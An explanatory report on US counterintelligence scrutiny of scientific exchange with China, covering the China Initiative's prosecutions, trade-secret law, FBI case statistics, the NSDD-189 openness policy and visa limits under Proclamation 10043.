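# Counterintelligence scrutiny of US–China scientific exchange, from the China Initiative to AI

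## What do security officials fear from scientific exchange with China?

Scientific exchange between the United States and China includes students, visiting researchers, joint papers, shared grants and conferences. It grew from almost nothing after the two countries opened diplomatic relations in 1979, and by the 2010s China sent more students to American universities than any other country. For most of that time the US government encouraged the exchange. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and related offences linked to China, which ran until February 2022. Counterintelligence, government work to detect and stop foreign spying, including the covert collection of technology, became a regular part of university life.

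The scrutiny now reaches artificial intelligence, where this report distinguishes safety research from capability research. AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems controllable, reliable and hard to misuse, or to measure whether they are. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply.

In a brochure for universities, the FBI (2024) described a Chinese government that uses every opening, "from academic collaboration to economic espionage", to gain a strategic edge. The phrase groups a lawful activity with a federal crime, and much of the later dispute over the scrutiny starts with that grouping. Officials mean it fairly literally. They worry about everything American laboratories lose to a military and commercial rival, including what leaves the country legally.

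The worry is greater because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology between civilian institutions and its armed forces, which Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in 2015. If a civilian university passes its results to the army, an American working with it on heat-resistant materials cannot know where the results will end up. Congressional reports have listed joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships as ways into the system, according to a 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq. The policy is weak evidence about any one person, though. In internal reports described in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling*, FBI analysts judged that a Chinese citizen's link to the army's civilian service was an unreliable sign of concealment and an even poorer sign of technology transfer.

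Security officials can point to the early case of Qian Xuesen to argue that one trained person may help a rival more than a stolen file. Qian came from China to study in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped to found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He did classified work for the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him, then kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would become outdated. In 1955 the United States sent him to China, as Beijing released captured American airmen, and he went on to lead China's early missile programme. Nobody ever proved that he had spied. Critics can argue that Qian had made his career in America,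 and that China gained his expertise because the US government acted on its suspicions.

### The channels, and the law that fits each

Spying by intelligence officers is the most obvious channel. An officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, may pose as a university administrator and invite an American engineer to give a paid lecture. Xu Yanjun, whom a US jury convicted in 2021, approached an engineer at GE Aviation in roughly this way. The Espionage Act covers information about national defence, and a separate statute makes it a crime to act in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the Attorney General. If the officer has diplomatic immunity, the US government can only expel him.

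Insiders are employees who take what their employer lets them see. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, ranks them as the most damaging channel. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (ITIF, 2025) also lists Chinese subsidiaries and consulting fronts that hire American staff and pass their know-how to state-owned firms. Its examples of insiders come mostly from industry and include Xiaoqing Zheng at General Electric and Xiaorong You, who worked at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical. Trade-secret law fits such cases well because the company owned something, kept it secret and lost it, and a prosecutor can compare the missing files with the employee's access records.

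Failing to disclose a foreign post is a different kind of wrong because it need not involve any transfer of information. If a professor leaves a salary from a Chinese university off an application for a US federal grant, the funding agency cannot tell whether somebody else is paying for the same work or whether the professor has promised the results elsewhere. The remedies are those for dishonesty: charges of false statements or fraud, loss of the grant, or a civil claim against the university. Ohio State University paid the government $2.1 million to settle a case over unreported China ties among federally funded staff, according to *中國威脅》川普政府上任以來逮捕中國間諜人數增加88%* (洪, 2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Sankei. Prosecutors find lies easier to prove than espionage, but a conviction for lying about a post proves only that the person concealed it.

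Foreign posts often come through talent programmes, state schemes that pay researchers abroad to work for or return to the sponsoring country. The best known, China's Thousand Talents, dates from 2008. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, explained the concern in a July 2020 speech by describing an applicant named Shi, who had promised to "digest" and "absorb" an American company's technology for Chinese state-owned enterprises. Wray said the conspirators patented the stolen process in China and then offered the company a joint venture based on it.

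Shi's application reads like a plan for theft, and ITIF calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the whole programme. But most countries try to lure their scientists home, and paying a researcher to move breaks no American law. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), US guidance from August 2025 acknowledges that taking part in a talent plan "is not illegal", but warns of export-control violations, economic espionage and conflicts of interest that may come with it. Membership alone can therefore justify a question or a condition on a grant, but a criminal charge has to rest on what a member does or hides.

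Criminal law is even harder to apply to students who return to China. Wray counts researchers and graduate students among what he calls "non-traditional collectors", and officials point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work. They reason that a student may arrive with no bad intention and face a demand from the authorities after going home. That is possible, and because no consular interview can rule it out, the argument tends to widen from suspects to whole categories of applicant. Yet a graduate who goes back to Shanghai knowing how to run a clean room has committed no offence. Unless the student takes proprietary material or lies on a form, the government's tools are preventive. It can refuse the visa, or require a licence before a laboratory shares controlled technology with a foreign national (the "deemed export" rule).

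The last concern is lawful learning from open publication. Anyone in Beijing may read an American journal article, repeat the experiment and improve on it, and American scientists do the same with Chinese articles. Courts cannot punish this, and the only way to prevent it is not to publish the result.

### Economic espionage and trade-secret theft

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, both concerning trade secrets. A trade secret is, in essence, information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, so neither offence covers a published finding.

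Under 18 U.S.C. § 1831, economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Theft here includes copying, sending or knowingly receiving the secret, as well as attempting or conspiring to do so. An individual can face up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. An organisation can be fined up to $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater.

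Trade-secret theft under section 1832 does not require the involvement of a foreign state. The prosecutor must show that the thief intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum prison term is 10 years. *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Doyle, 2013), a guide for members of Congress, draws the same distinction between section 1832, which concerns knowing injury to the owner, and section 1831, which concerns benefit to a foreign power.

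In a Chinese case, the link to the state is usually the hard part to prove. The Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived manual for prosecutors, interprets "benefit" broadly to include a reputational, strategic or tactical gain. A company counts as a foreign instrumentality if a government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it, and Congress wanted a practical test of whether the government directs the company's activities. A company may therefore qualify with only a ten per cent state stake, and majority state ownership is not conclusive. If a foreign company steals a secret and the evidence shows no state sponsorship or coordinated intelligence activity, prosecutors should charge it under section 1832 instead.

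China's economy makes it hard to separate theft for the state from theft for private gain, since private firms receive state funds and host Party committees. An engineer who steals a design to start a business in Shenzhen may hope for a municipal subsidy, and two juries could reasonably disagree about whether he knew he was benefiting a foreign government. Counting only section 1831 convictions will therefore miss some thefts that helped the Chinese state, while adding every section 1832 case with a Chinese defendant will count some thefts for private gain as espionage.

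### What the FBI's 2,000 cases can show

The number officials have quoted most often is larger than either tally. On 14 April 2021 Wray told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the FBI had "over 2,000 investigations that tie back to the Chinese government". He also said that economic espionage investigations alone had risen by about 1,300 per cent over several years, and that the bureau opened a new China investigation every ten hours.

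Not all of the 2,000 cases involve technology, let alone science. Just before giving the figure, Wray described Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to threaten and harass members of the diaspora on American soil. The Los Angeles Times later reported all 2,000 as economic espionage cases, which Wray had not said. The same article includes a more useful figure from a 2020 conference, where Wray spoke of about 1,000 investigations into attempts to steal American technology. The 1,300 per cent increase is hard to interpret because he gave no starting number. It could mean growth from 10 cases to 140, or from 100 to 1,400.

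The reported number of active investigations also barely changed. Axios (2020) reported "more than 2,000" in June 2020, and a month later OODA Loop, a security news site, reported that China accounted for about half of the FBI's 5,000 counterintelligence cases. In January 2022 Wray still put the number at "over 2,000", now with a new case every 12 hours, according to ClearanceJobs (2022). At the reported rates, agents would have opened about 1,200 to 1,400 cases between June 2020 and January 2022. Either they closed cases about as fast as they opened them, or "over 2,000" was a loose minimum that nobody updated.

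An open investigation shows that the FBI thought a suspicion worth pursuing. The number of investigations can rise because spying has increased or because agents have been told to look harder at China. Court results give only a partial check. By September 2021 the China Initiative had produced 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and 16 for economic espionage or trade-secret theft, according to figures the Justice Department gave the Los Angeles Times. So few prosecutions from 2,000 files should lower estimates of how many files concerned a provable theft from a laboratory. The remaining files may still have involved real spying, because counterintelligence officers often prefer to watch a network, expel its members or keep their sources secret. In NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026), Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst,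 said she would rather know how many networks the bureau had exposed and halted than how many people it had arrested.

The newest official figures count arrests, which are firmer evidence than open files. In September 2026 Kash Patel, Wray's successor, told senators that counterintelligence work had led to more than 130 arrests in the 18 months since President Trump's second term began. Sixty were tied to China, 88 per cent more than in the previous 18 months, 洪 reported, which implies about 32 in the earlier period. The 60 cover every kind of Chinese operation, and an arrest is only an accusation. Two months earlier Patel had claimed that 113 spies had been arrested but gave no reporting period, baseline or method, according to IBTimes UK's *US Facing New Threat Wave?*. Five people familiar with the bureau told NPR that many field offices had filled only 50 to 60 per cent of their counterintelligence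 posts because managers had moved agents to immigration and violent crime. The FBI called this false. If the five are right, China-related arrests nearly doubled while the number of people looking for spies fell, and the arrest count is a poor guide to the threat.

### Why the United States left fundamental research open

American officials had the same argument earlier about scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, the government used export-control rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. According to Physics Today, several scientific societies protested, and a few began to censor themselves.

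On 21 September 1985, President Reagan issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the funding agency had to classify it, and had to consider doing so before awarding the grant. The aim was to avoid having work that was unclassified but still off limits to foreigners.

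The Reagan administration reasoned that American security depends on scientific leadership, which in turn depends on a creative research environment where ideas move freely. Restrictions that slow a rival also slow Americans, who read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Reagan's staff also had the findings of a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel had concluded in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a significant amount of American technology, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

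The ban on other restrictions ends with the words "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a critique from the time, treated that phrase as a loophole that could let the administration bring controls back. Physics Today objected more to the power to review research already under way "for potential classification", which could turn a scientist's open project into a secret one.

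NSDD-189 is still in force, and export rules follow it. Technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish is generally exempt from controls on goods and know-how with both civil and military uses, provided that the researchers accept no secrecy conditions. According to the legal analysis on Mondaq, Washington's concern with China is putting pressure on the directive's premise that openness is an advantage rather than a weakness.

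That pressure has a reasonable basis, because Corson's finding does not automatically apply to China. Few Soviet citizens ever trained in American laboratories, whereas Chinese students have come in the hundreds of thousands, and people working in a laboratory learn skills that are never published. The directive itself said that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry grew closer. These are reasons to measure again how much leaks through universities, this time to China, which the FBI's count of open cases does not measure.

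## What did the China Initiative prosecute, and how did the cases end?

Prosecutions are a firmer test than open investigations because a prosecutor has to say what a defendant did and prove it. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 by announcing that a grand jury had indicted the Taiwanese chip maker United Microelectronics (UMC), the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua and three Taiwanese individuals over the alleged theft of memory-chip secrets from Micron, an American firm. Sessions (2018), in *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*, put the value of the secrets at up to $8.75 billion. He said his department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016, and three people since the start of 2017.

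### From trade secrets to grant forms

Sessions put John Demers, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, in charge of a group that included a senior FBI executive and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts. The Justice Department's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) listed ten goals. Most had little to do with universities. The first concerned trade-secret theft, and others concerned unregistered lobbying, foreign investment, telecoms supply chains and bribery by Chinese companies. One, however, was a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", such as laboratory researchers, whom China was co-opting "into transferring technology contrary to U.S. interests".

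Acting contrary to US interests is not a crime, so prosecutors needed some other charge. Adam Hickey, one of Demers's deputies, came close to admitting this in the Justice Department's *The China Initiative* (2020), a review of the initiative's second year. He acknowledged that joining a talent programme is lawful and said that the research involved "may not always be protected as a trade secret". The department therefore prosecuted deception about Chinese ties. In that second year it charged ten academics with fraud, false statements, tax offences, smuggling and other crimes, and brought three new economic espionage cases.

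Pressure from the Justice Department's leadership probably contributed to the drift. In *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative*, a defence of the programme for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Ellis (2022) points out that federal prosecutors work in 93 fairly independent offices but listen closely to the leadership when they choose cases. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the Los Angeles Times that the result was a demand for indictments of people with a "nexus to China". Former officials have also said they meant the academic cases as a message to other professors.

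### Counting the cases

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so anyone counting them had to compile a list first. Reporters at MIT Technology Review started with the department's press releases and checked them against court documents in PACER, the federal courts' online archive. They also added cases that officials had acknowledged as part of the initiative but left off the department's web page. They described the method in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021).

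The database, published in December 2021, held 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors had convicted roughly a quarter of the defendants, but many cases were still pending. Some defendants, including Chinese military hackers, live in China and will probably never face an American jury.

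Bloomberg looked only at the 50 cases on the department's page that dated from after the launch. In 38 per cent of them, the defendants were researchers or professors accused of fraud or visa fraud. Economic Espionage Act cases made up 20 per cent and hacking cases 16 per cent, while three cases involved charges of actual espionage. Bloomberg sent these figures to the press office for comment in November 2021, and they appear in internal Justice Department emails.

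The same emails show how loosely officials kept the list. One entry was the case of a Chinese citizen accused of financing a ring that smuggled at least 1,500 protected turtles. After MIT Technology Review asked about it, a spokesman wrote that the case had nothing to do with the Chinese government and told colleagues to take it down. In the same update the office removed cases that had ended in dismissal or acquittal, which made the programme look more successful than it was, though it left the original press releases online with a note of the outcome. Wu (2021), writing for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, had already complained that the department's online report omitted failed cases.

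Marc Raimondi, a former department spokesman, defended the list's mix of cases. He told the MIT Technology Review reporter that the initiative had never been limited to economic espionage, and that a ransomware task force would likewise count a money-laundering charge against a hacker. That is fair, but it means that a theft conviction in one part of the programme is no evidence that the academic cases were sound.

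According to the Justice Department's own figures, by September 2021 it had won four convictions from its 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions. The Los Angeles Times found that the department had not offered evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets in any of the four. The 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade-secret theft had also produced four convictions or guilty pleas. Other counts of the academic cases are higher, probably because they include visiting researchers accused of visa fraud. Lynch, Raymond and Lee, reporting for Reuters in February 2022, found about 20, of which at least nine had ended in dismissal or acquittal. Federal prosecutions rarely fail so often. In a typical year, about nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty.

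### Four professors

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an American citizen since 2000, was returning from China in January 2020 when agents waiting at Boston's airport questioned him and demanded his phone and computer. A year later, more than ten agents arrested him at home. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations in a 2017 grant application to the Energy Department and of leaving a foreign bank account off a tax document. The complaint did not allege spying, but Andrew Lelling, then US attorney for Massachusetts, told reporters the case was partly "about loyalty to China".

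The case against Chen failed over what the grant form had required him to disclose. The $19 million he had allegedly collected from a Chinese university had gone to MIT, which advertised the partnership on its website. On 4 January 2022, almost a year after the arrest, prosecutors asked Anthony Schwartz, an official in the Energy Department's Office of Science, about seven affiliations Chen had allegedly concealed. Schwartz did not believe Chen had needed to disclose any of them, according to a memo described in CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. Prosecutors dropped every charge within weeks.

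Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative. FBI agents visited him in 2018, looking for espionage, but found none, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2024), an advocacy group. In early 2020 prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and false statements, accusing him of hiding a post at a Chinese university from NASA. Congress forbids NASA to fund joint work with China, so the government argued that Hu had obtained the money by deceit. The jury deadlocked in June 2021. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but in September the judge acquitted Hu, finding no harm to NASA and no evidence that Hu knew the funding ban applied to Chinese universities. Judges seldom grant such acquittals because they must view all the evidence in the prosecution's favour, as Representative Ted Lieu, a former prosecutor, told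 the attorney general at a hearing.

Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, spent about five years in the courts. Prosecutors said he had concealed a part-time job at a Chinese university from the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF). His lawyers said the FBI's tip had come from a disgruntled visiting scholar who was trying to extort him (Ambrose, 2022, *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*). In 2022 a jury acquitted Tao of half the fraud charges but convicted him of the other half and of making a false statement to his university. That September the judge threw out the fraud verdicts because the government could not show a scheme to deprive the agencies or the university of something of value (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*).

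In January 2023 the judge sentenced Tao to time served, and Tao appealed his one remaining conviction, which was for misreporting a conflict of interest to his employer. Under the law he was charged with breaking, a false statement is a crime only if it is material, meaning that it could have influenced a government decision. In July 2024 a federal appeals panel voted two to one to reverse the conviction because it found no evidence that his statement could have affected a funding decision at either agency.

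The case against Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department and is not of Chinese descent, was much stronger. He falsely denied to investigators that he had taken part in the Thousand Talents programme. According to Ellis, he received a salary of $50,000 a month, $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory from the Wuhan University of Technology. Lieber carried some of the money out of China in his luggage, in $100 bills. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax offences. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a fine. He moved to a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025.

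Lieber's conviction is good evidence that prosecutors could win an academic case when the defendant had lied in answer to a clear question. But they did not charge Lieber with giving China a secret. In the cases of Chen, Hu and Tao, the government had trouble proving even that the researcher had broken a rule that he understood and that mattered to the agency.

### Xu Yanjun and the thefts

Prosecutors had to infer far less in the case of Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who courted a GE Aviation engineer. They could identify the officer, the secret and its owner for the jury, whereas in the professors' cases the government never named anything that had been stolen. Xu wanted GE's secret technology for making jet-engine fan blades from composite materials. After giving a paid lecture in China, the engineer began working with the FBI while Xu asked him for more specific information.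 In April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer, and police arrested Xu there. In November 2021 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and attempted theft of trade secrets. He received a 20-year sentence and returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Xu's arrest also came before the China Initiative began. Sessions cited GE Aviation as a victim in his speech launching the programme, and 20 of the cases on the department's page were older than the programme. Xu's conviction shows that Chinese intelligence officers target American technology, and that US agents could catch one without a special initiative.

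Other thefts do date from the programme's own years. In April 2021 a jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical, of stealing formulas for coatings inside drink cans. She and a Chinese corporate partner received millions of dollars in Chinese government grants to start a rival business, according to *DOJ Appointments at the Top and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2021), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In the Micron case, UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and agreed to pay $60 million, then the second-largest fine in a trade-secret case. But the government's larger claim in that case failed in 2024, when a judge acquitted the state-owned company Fujian Jinhua after a trial without a jury.

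### The inquiries at the National Institutes of Health

Most scientists who lost their jobs over undisclosed Chinese ties never went to court. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began its own inquiries in 2018. When NIH staff suspected that a scientist had hidden a foreign grant or post, they wrote to the scientist's university to ask for an explanation. The university then investigated the scientist, knowing that NIH could cut off its funding.

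By June 2020 NIH had looked into 189 scientists, and 54 of them had resigned or been dismissed. By early 2023 the number had reached 246, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. The agency received 651 allegations of foreign interference in all, according to *China Initiative Still Haunted*, a personal data project. NIH acknowledged that China accounted for the vast majority of its concerns but gave no figures for the scientists' citizenship or national origin.

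NIH did require scientists to disclose outside support, and losing a grant is a more proportionate penalty than prison for failing to do so. Some of the scientists had hidden substantial Chinese funding. But a university could force someone out on evidence that no judge had tested, and most of the files are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 103 had done anything serious. Daniel Olmos, a defence lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that he had advised as many as ten Chinese-born academics and that almost all had been fired or pressed to leave. Some of the dismissals were probably mistakes, judging by the criminal cases, where a court or an agency official could check the accusation.

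### What the programme's defenders say

Defenders cite the thefts first, and they are right that critics often overlook them. Ellis also credits the programme with results outside the courtroom: Chinese state media registered as foreign agents, regulators revoked or refused the American licences of three Chinese telecoms companies, and universities reported more than $6.5 billion in previously undisclosed foreign funding. The $6.5 billion is poor evidence that Chinese influence fell, since it includes money from Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Education Department was also pressing universities for the same information.

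The initiative's deterrent effect is harder to dismiss. Lelling, who had brought the case against Chen, told Reuters that researchers with foreign partners "are now scared to not disclose them". By then he thought the department should stop targeting academics, and CBS News quotes him as saying that the initiative had "drifted". His account is believable, and fuller disclosure has some value to a funding agency. But it may not have reduced technology transfer, because a scientist can declare a Chinese post and still share everything he knows. Frightening honest researchers also does harm, which a later section covers.

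Defenders also argue that prosecutors can lawfully charge disclosure offences in place of offences that the government cannot prove in public. Ellis writes that investigations may begin with classified intelligence, and that the agencies that gathered it are often unwilling to let prosecutors use it because a trial could expose their sources. Prosecutors can then still charge the defendant with submitting a false grant form, much as they charged Al Capone with tax evasion. The method is legal and sometimes sensible, but it depends on a clear rule that the defendant broke and good secret grounds for suspicion.

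Ellis himself undermines the first by conceding that, until a presidential memorandum of January 2021, agencies did not have to record much of the information that prosecutors needed in such cases. Many of the professors had filled in their forms before then.

The second is impossible to check from outside, because no one without a security clearance can tell a case with hidden proof from a case with none. But where inside evidence has come out, it has tended to help the accused. The Energy Department's own official cleared Chen. In its 2020 review, the Justice Department had presented the cases of six visiting researchers with concealed links to the Chinese army as a success. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped five such cases after FBI analysts questioned what those links proved. One of the five, Guan Lei, a computer science student visiting the University of California, Los Angeles, had spent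 more than eight months in jail. His supervisor told agents that the laboratory had nothing worth stealing and that Guan wrote the best code in it. The department did say that a large number of researchers with undeclared army links had fled the country after the FBI's interviews in the summer of 2020, but it did not say what any of them had taken.

### The charge of racial profiling

Civil rights groups said the programme treated Chinese ancestry as grounds for suspicion. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Organizations Appeal FBI’s Refusal to Disclose Government Records* describes the initiative as "framed in dangerous, overbroad terms" from the beginning. Nearly 90 per cent of defendants were of Chinese heritage, but that figure alone cannot settle whether the groups were right, because any programme aimed at the Chinese state will charge many Chinese people, including officials and hackers who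 have never lived in America.

A better test is whether prosecutors applied the same standard of evidence to everyone. If they charged people of Chinese heritage on weaker evidence, more of those cases should fail. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), written for the Committee of 100, lawyer and visiting scholar Andrew Kim examined cases under the Act from 1996 to 2020. MIT Technology Review reported that defendants of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to face charges and significantly less likely to be convicted. The pattern fits unequal treatment, though the comparison is fair only if it excludes defendants who are in China and never stand trial.

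Kim also found that just under half of all the defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China, whereas the Justice Department had cited a figure of about 80 per cent to justify the initiative. The department's figure covers only economic espionage, while Kim's also includes ordinary trade-secret theft.

Ellis replies that the bias comes from Beijing. He writes that China's talent programmes treat "overseas" recruits, meaning the Chinese diaspora, separately from "foreign" ones such as Lieber, and that its security services assume ethnic Chinese owe them help whatever their citizenship. He compares the initiative with Irish Republican Army investigations, which probably involved a disproportionate number of Irish Americans. The Cato Institute's *PRC Espionage* counters with a study that found Chinese Americans rarely spied for China.

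Both can be true, since a service may recruit mainly among ethnic Chinese and still recruit very few of them. The Irish comparison works for a case like Xu's, where agents had a spy and traced his contacts, but less well for the professors. Critics say that agents started with people who had Chinese ties and then searched for an offence, and Hu's case went roughly that way. Scientists born in China are the most likely to hold a visiting post in Wuhan or have old classmates there, so a search that starts with such ties will fall mostly on them, even if no agent bears them ill will.

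### Olsen's review

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in the autumn of 2021 and soon began a review of the programme. He announced the result on 23 February 2022 in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He ended the China Initiative as a name and as a way of grouping cases, and replaced it with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. He said the grouping had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Democrats in Congress welcomed the change, while several Republicans attacked it, and attempts to revive the programme followed.

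Olsen kept China a priority, saying its government "stands apart" from other threats, and continued the prosecutions for espionage, hacking and trade-secret theft. He set a higher standard for academic cases, which his division would supervise, weighing the evidence of intent, materiality and a connection to national or economic security. If that evidence was weak, the division might prefer a civil or administrative penalty. A researcher who voluntarily corrected an omission would have a good argument against prosecution. Hu's case would probably have failed the new standard on intent, and Chen's on materiality.

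Olsen told reporters that he had found no indication of bias, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022). His review was of limited use for deciding this. He called its purpose "forward-looking", said the key question was whether the programme still suited the department's needs, and published no data on how agents had picked their suspects. Reports differ on whether he thought the programme had harmed research. CBS News reported that he said it had chilled science, while the South China Morning Post's *US ending China Initiative amid concerns over racial profiling* reported that the review found no evidence of talented scientists being put off. In the speech itself, he said the concern about a chill came from what scientists had told him.

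He said he was "comfortable" with the cases still pending, which included those of Tao and two other academics. Zhengdong Cheng, a chemical engineer whom Texas A&M University had fired, pleaded guilty that September to making false statements to NASA. He was sentenced to the 13 months he had already spent in custody, and he agreed to repay an $86,876 grant and pay a $20,000 fine. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, was accused of fraudulently obtaining $151,099 from the NSF. The judge threw out the fraud charges, and the jury acquitted him of lying to the agency but convicted him of failing to report a Chinese bank account on his tax returns. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge gave him a year's probation and a $600 fine.

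## How have visa rules limited Chinese researchers?

In fiscal year 2021 alone, consular officers refused almost 2,000 visas under Proclamation 10043, a presidential order that remained in force after the China Initiative ended. The initiative's cases had about 150 defendants. Consular officers did not have to show that any of the applicants had done something wrong. American courts seldom review visa refusals, so judges rarely test the evidence as they did in the professors' cases.

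### From the interview to the security review

Graduate students need a place at an American university before they can apply for a visa. The university issues a form that they take to a US consulate, usually to request an F visa, while visiting researchers more often request a J visa. At the interview, a consular officer asks what they will study, who will pay and what they plan to do afterwards. The officer must refuse anyone who fails to show that they qualify for a temporary visa, which for F students includes an intention to go home. Failure to show eligibility was the most common ground for refusing temporary visas in fiscal 2022, with about 1.02 million findings across all nationalities, according to the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*. Chinese scientists therefore have to persuade the consulate that they will return to China, even though security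 officials fear their return.

Applicants in sensitive fields may also face a security review. US law bars anyone an officer has reason to believe is coming to spy or break export laws. The State Department's *Technology Alert List* (2002) set out critical fields to help officers recognise such cases. *9 FAM 40.31 Exhibit I*, part of the department's 2012 manual for consular officers, described the list as only a guide. Whenever a case raised the question of illegal technology transfer, the consulate had to request an opinion, known as Visas Mantis, from Washington.

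Several agencies then review the file while the consulate withholds the visa. The procedures and the current list are almost entirely secret, according to the law firm Visaserve's *VISAS MANTIS and Implications for Trump’s “Extreme Vetting”*, so applicants are unlikely to learn what caused a delay. Formally, the wait usually counts as a refusal that the officer can later reverse.

Final visa refusals for espionage or technology transfer are rare. In fiscal 2022, the State Department recorded 351 findings on these grounds for temporary visas across all countries. Officers need a reason to suspect the individual applicant, and a young materials scientist with a clean record doesn't give them one. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes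 that before 2020 the department argued it lacked adequate powers to refuse Chinese applicants it considered a risk.

In June 2018 the State Department began to limit visas for some Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing to one year, down from up to five. Students could still stay for as long as they remained enrolled, because a visa governs only entry to the country. But a student who went home for a funeral or attended a conference abroad might need a new visa to return, which meant another review. The government could therefore check students more often if they travelled, which gave them a reason to stay in the United States.

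### Whom Proclamation 10043 bars

President Trump signed *Proclamation 10043* on 29 May 2020, and it took effect three days later. It applies to Chinese citizens who want an F or J visa for study or research above undergraduate level and who have a connection with a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. The connection can be current funding, or past or present study, employment or research. It sets no time limit on past connections, so a degree from ten years ago counts as much as a current job.

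The proclamation exempts US permanent residents, the spouses of US citizens and permanent residents, people whose entry would serve the national interest, and anyone in a field that "would not contribute" to military-civil fusion. The secretary of state decides whom it covers "in his or her sole discretion". It also directed the secretary to consider revoking the visas of students already in the country. The proclamation stays in force until a president ends it.

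The text does not name the organisations it covers. It defines military-civil fusion as Chinese action to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. Other parts of the US government use the term differently, as Zwetsloot and colleagues show. The Defense Department's definition, for instance, mostly concerns integrating China's own civilian and military industries. A Chinese university can fit that definition by doing defence research at home, without diverting foreign technology.

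The three researchers identified 11 universities that the order most likely covers. Seven are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which answer to China's industry ministry and have long-standing ties to the army and the arms industry. They include Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The other four are Sichuan University, Tianjin University, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. By the end of 2020 all 11 were on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

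Applicants' experience fits this list. *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes a handwritten note on one refusal sheet giving the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology". The World (2021) reported visa refusals for graduates of the posts and telecommunications university.

### How many people it keeps out

To estimate how many students the order would affect each year, Zwetsloot and colleagues started with the employment reports that Chinese universities publish about their graduates. In 2019, about 2,850 people went directly from the 11 universities to further study in the United States. Where a report gave only the total going abroad, the researchers assumed that 32 per cent had gone to the United States, the average at other universities. They treated 2,850 as a minimum because it left out people who had worked for a few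 years first or who held Chinese government scholarships. Their final estimate, in which they had low confidence, was 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

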